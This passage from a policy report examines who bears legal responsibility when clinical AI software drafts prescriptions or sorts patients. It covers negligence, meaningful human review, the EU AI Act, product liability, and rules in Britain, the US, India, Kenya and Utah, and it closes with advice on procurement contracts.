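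An officer who uses software can be at fault in two new ways, by following advice that turns out to be wrong or by rejecting advice that turns out to be right. A court would probably judge either choice by what a reasonable officer would have done, which often means following the national guidelines. If she approves amoxicillin for a child with a recorded allergy, "the computer suggested it" is a weak defence. Her position is worse if she dismisses a warning about the allergy, because the record shows that she knew about it.

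A clinician is legally safer rejecting AI advice that departs from the guidelines, even if following it would have worked better. Negligence law encourages clinicians to accept AI advice when it agrees with standard practice and to ignore it otherwise, which limits the benefit of software whose advice is better than the guidelines. Courts have decided few such cases, so this is an inference from older law.

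Records of alerts add to the pressure. Each dismissed alert is a dated entry that a patient's lawyer can ask for, whereas an officer who forgets to ask about allergies without being prompted leaves little trace. An officer who worries about being sued may accept all the advice, even where much of it is poor, as it was in Kano. An employer can reduce this pressure with a written rule that it will judge an officer's refusal by what she knew at the time and defend her if her reasons were sound.

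### A reviewer who only absorbs the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame for the system's failure and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which much of the blame fell on operators who had limited control over systems that many others had designed.

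A doctor who has half an hour to approve 200 draft prescriptions has nine seconds for each. Her approval hardly protects the patient, but she carries the risk, while the ministry saves staff time and the developer can point out that a doctor signed. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks it over.

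Defenders of sign-off reply that patients need a person who answers to them. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue the software. The girl's mother wants someone to explain what happened, correct the record and arrange compensation. If the clinic, the ministry and the developer all blame one another, a name on the prescription at least tells her whom to approach first.

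This reply is right that someone must be named, but that person needn't be the reviewer. A ministry could name a senior doctor who runs the whole service and can change a threshold or switch off the software. The ministry would pay compensation, and reviewers would answer only for errors they had a fair chance to catch.

### What makes a review meaningful

To have a chance of catching an error, a reviewer needs enough time and information, and the authority to reject a draft without penalty. Time is the easiest of these to check, because the software records how long each draft stays open. The staffing budget also has to include time for review, or the reviewer will take it from other patients.

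She needs to see the information the software used and be able to find out more, for example by examining the girl or phoning her mother. She also needs to know the reason for the advice. Experts in PATH's discussions gave the example of tools for monitoring unborn babies, where health workers have to understand and explain why the software rated a patient as high-risk.

A person without authority over treatment can't give meaningful approval. The same experts thought community health workers can sort patients, but medical officers should make the decisions. A ministry that asked community workers to approve drafted prescriptions would make them responsible for decisions they have no power to make. Authority also requires an alternative treatment, because an officer who rejects a drafted prescription at a clinic with only one antibiotic has little else to offer the child.

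Penda's comparisons between officers, which helped to reduce unresolved alerts, would become a penalty if managers tied them to pay or promotion. A ministry can check the refusal rate for signs of trouble. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers have refused none of 2,000 drafts, they have let through about 60 errors, so at least one of the conditions is probably missing.

### What the EU's rules require, and when

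The EU's AI Act classes AI that diagnoses or recommends treatment as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The law, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check that oversight works, which is harder than checking that a system has a stop button. People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it, as the Pakistani doctors with 20 hours of training were.

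Article 14 requires people to approve each output for only one use, identifying people remotely from features such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For prescribing, oversight must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so the article permits all five designs in principle. A ministry would still struggle to justify letting software prescribe dangerous drugs alone, because no one could override a prescription before the patient took it.

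Health services that use the system have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous, and tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. Article 26 covers most of the conditions for meaningful review, but neither article sets a minimum time for it. A health service could formally comply with Article 26 by assigning a trained doctor who has nine seconds to review each draft.

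None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

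The date when the rules start to apply to a sorting tool depends on what the tool does. The European Commission's examples of Annex III uses include software that ranks emergency department patients without assessing them clinically, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. The rules apply to these tools eight months earlier than to diagnostic software.

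Diagnostic software may never come under Article 14. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them, although it could add specific rules later. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the pending revision of device law to settle the question. If the proposal is adopted, device law would still govern the software's safety, but an emergency queue tool could face stricter rules on human oversight than a tool that drafts prescriptions.

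Compensation will change sooner, because new EU product liability rules will cover software and AI from 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. Liability also covers updates, because a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply them, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from that date, so older software stays under the old rules.

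This helps most where no clinician made the decision. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court will have to decide whether that means no errors, fewer errors than a clinical officer, or no more errors than the label states. A health service should be careful about altering the software, because it counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market.

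The EU has no matching rules for carelessness. It withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* says would have covered a breach of a duty of care. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back. Italy now has its own rules. Since 30 September, people harmed by AI there can benefit from a presumption that the AI caused the damage and can claim directly from the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Leaving out required human oversight of a high-risk system is also now a crime in Italy if it endangers life.

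### Britain and the United States

Britain regulates medical software as a device, and approval doesn't require a person to review every case. Software can therefore sort or clear images if regulators have approved it for that purpose. It can't prescribe alone, because British medicines law reserves prescribing for listed professions.

A national commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received 761 responses to its call for evidence. In each group of respondents, between 77% and 88% said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps, Mondaq reports. Many clinicians didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, which they use to report side effects of drugs, also covers AI devices.

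In October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but this did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). One recommendation, staged authorisation, would let developers introduce software under restrictions while they gather evidence, much as Utah does, but under a device regulator. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to a learner driver's plates. The Law Commission also proposed in October that Britain treat software as a product, as the EU does. Its final report is due in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

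In the United States, a 2016 federal law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. Much checking and drafting software can therefore avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that reads medical images can't use this exemption. The FDA allows software to act alone for some tasks. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the photographs.

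States decide who may practise medicine, and about 40 have passed laws on how far providers can use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight. The laws vary widely. California lets only a licensed clinician refuse an insurance claim because the care isn't medically necessary. Illinois bars AI from making independent decisions in therapy but lets therapists use it for administrative work. Both laws leave room for AI to draft documents but don't prevent clinicians from approving the drafts too quickly.

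### WHO, India, Kenya and Rwanda

WHO's guidance isn't binding on governments. Its 2021 guidance on AI ethics says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. In 2024 WHO advised governments to have a regulator assess and approve generative models meant for healthcare, and to require independent audits after release of those used on a large scale. The 2021 principle on its face limits AI to checking and drafting, but WHO evidently doesn't take control to mean that a person must approve each case, since in 2021 it also accepted software in place of human readers for tuberculosis X-rays.

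India has the clearest rule for consultations. Its 2020 telemedicine guidelines forbid AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing. AI may support a doctor, but the doctor must give the final advice or prescription. The suggestions in eSanjeevani fit this rule because the doctor decides. A WhatsApp chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions fits it less well, unless general information doesn't count as counselling. The guidelines cover remote consultations, not the software that sorts chest X-rays.

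Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if a machine alone made it, with exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation. Where an exception applies, the organisation must tell the person in writing, and she can ask for a new decision that isn't purely automated. If software sent the girl home, her mother could therefore demand that a person look at the case, provided someone had told her that software made the decision. Rwanda's data protection law of 2021 contains a similar right.

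| Rules | Checking and drafting | Sorting | Acting with later review, or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2027 and 2028) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if oversight suits the risk |
| UK device and medicines law | Yes | Yes, for approved uses | Not for prescribing |
| US device law | Yes, often without FDA review | Yes, usually with FDA authorisation | Yes for some diagnoses, with authorisation |
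| US state laws | Mostly yes | Varies | Varies; prescribing usually needs a waiver |
| WHO guidance | Yes | Yes for tuberculosis X-rays | At odds with the 2021 principle |
| India's telemedicine guidelines | Yes | Not covered | No |
| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Yes | Within the exceptions, with a right to a human decision | Same as for sorting |

These rules miss cases that fall between the table's columns. A doctor who approves every draft without reading it satisfies the Indian rule, although the software has in effect prescribed. A law could cover such cases with a test of whether the person really influenced the result. The EU's highest court moved in that direction in 2023 when it ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

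### What Utah's agreements leave open

Utah's pilots test lifting the rules that reserve prescribing for clinicians. In the three agreements it announced in October, the state promised only not to enforce certain conduct rules against each company and some affiliated clinicians. Holland & Knight points out that this does not protect them from liability or change the professional standard of care. A patient harmed by a wrong acne prescription from Nolla's software can still sue. Federal law also still applies, including the requirement for a prescription and the FDA's authority over devices.

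It is much less clear whom the patient would sue, and for what. The standard of care describes what a competent clinician does, and a court would have to decide how it applies to a company whose software chose the drug. Nolla's prescription records carry the identification number of an overseeing prescriber, which helps pharmacies and regulators trace a case. But in the last stage, physicians may review as little as 10% of cases, so up to 90% of these records would link a clinician to a decision she never saw. If a court treated her as the prescriber, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an error she had little control over.

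Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the earlier agreement with Doctronic. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises the opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. A patient who accepted those terms might find that the company denies responsibility, the reviewing physician never saw the renewal, and the state promised only not to intervene. The article also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or a public report of Doctronic's own findings.

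The state has since addressed some of these points. It has published results, begun an independent review and, in May, proposed that Doctronic remove the disclaimers. American courts have often refused to enforce waivers of liability for medical negligence, though a company could argue that it sells software and doesn't practise medicine. The agreement could have avoided that dispute with a sentence making Doctronic responsible for the AI's renewals as a physician is for hers.

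When members of the Medical Licensing Board brought up liability, the head of the state's AI office told them that physicians could not opt out of AI renewals because the choice belonged to the patient, KUER reports. A doctor who prescribed a blood thinner for three months, expecting to see the patient again, therefore can't stop the AI from renewing it. She should not have to answer for the renewal, but she may have to prove that she had planned a visit.

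Daniel Aaron, a law professor and doctor at the University of Utah, told KUER that neither federal nor state checks were protecting patients, since the FDA had signalled a hands-off approach and Utah had waived its own rules. He wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot. His criticism is weaker while physicians still approve every renewal in advance.

### What a public buyer can put in the contract

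A ministry can settle many of these questions when it buys the software. Britain's commission recommended that contracts clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The contract should state who pays when the software is wrong, require the company to carry insurance, and forbid terms under which patients give up their claims.

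It should also require logs, because without them nobody can establish what happened. A useful log records what the software received, which version was running, what it advised, whether the advice appeared on the screen, and what the worker did. After the infant's death in Penda's first study, nobody knew whether the clinician had seen the alert. Article 26 requires health services to keep logs for at least six months. That is too short, because the new EU liability rules give a patient three years to claim after learning of the harm, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that take long to appear.

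Health services and developers need to tell each other about serious incidents. Article 26 requires the health service to inform the developer, then the distributor and the authorities. The contract can also require the developer to alert every clinic that uses the software when one of them reports a serious error. If the software confuses two drugs in one district, clinics in the other districts should hear about it that day.

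A clinic needs notice of model changes because its own tests apply only to the version it tested. The Manila tuberculosis team learned that an update would probably need a new threshold. Britain's commission favours plans in which the regulator agrees in advance what a developer may change, and Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) notes that these would spare developers repeated submissions. A buyer can also ask for, say, a month's notice, results on a fixed set of local cases and the option to keep the old version meanwhile. A company that builds on another firm's LLM may be unable to promise that the old version will stay available, and the ministry should check this before it signs.

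A ministry should have the right to stop using a system without paying a fee or proving fault. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system safely, but a ministry can use that power only if it has budgeted for staff who can take over the work.

Lastly, the contract should ensure that patients are told about the AI. Article 26 requires health services to inform people about AI that makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for Annex III uses, so the duty would cover an emergency queue tool but not a medical device that drafts prescriptions. Healthcare Management reports that Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know when AI is in use and who is accountable if something goes wrong. The girl's prescription could state that software chose the drug, whether a clinician checked it, and which number her mother can call.
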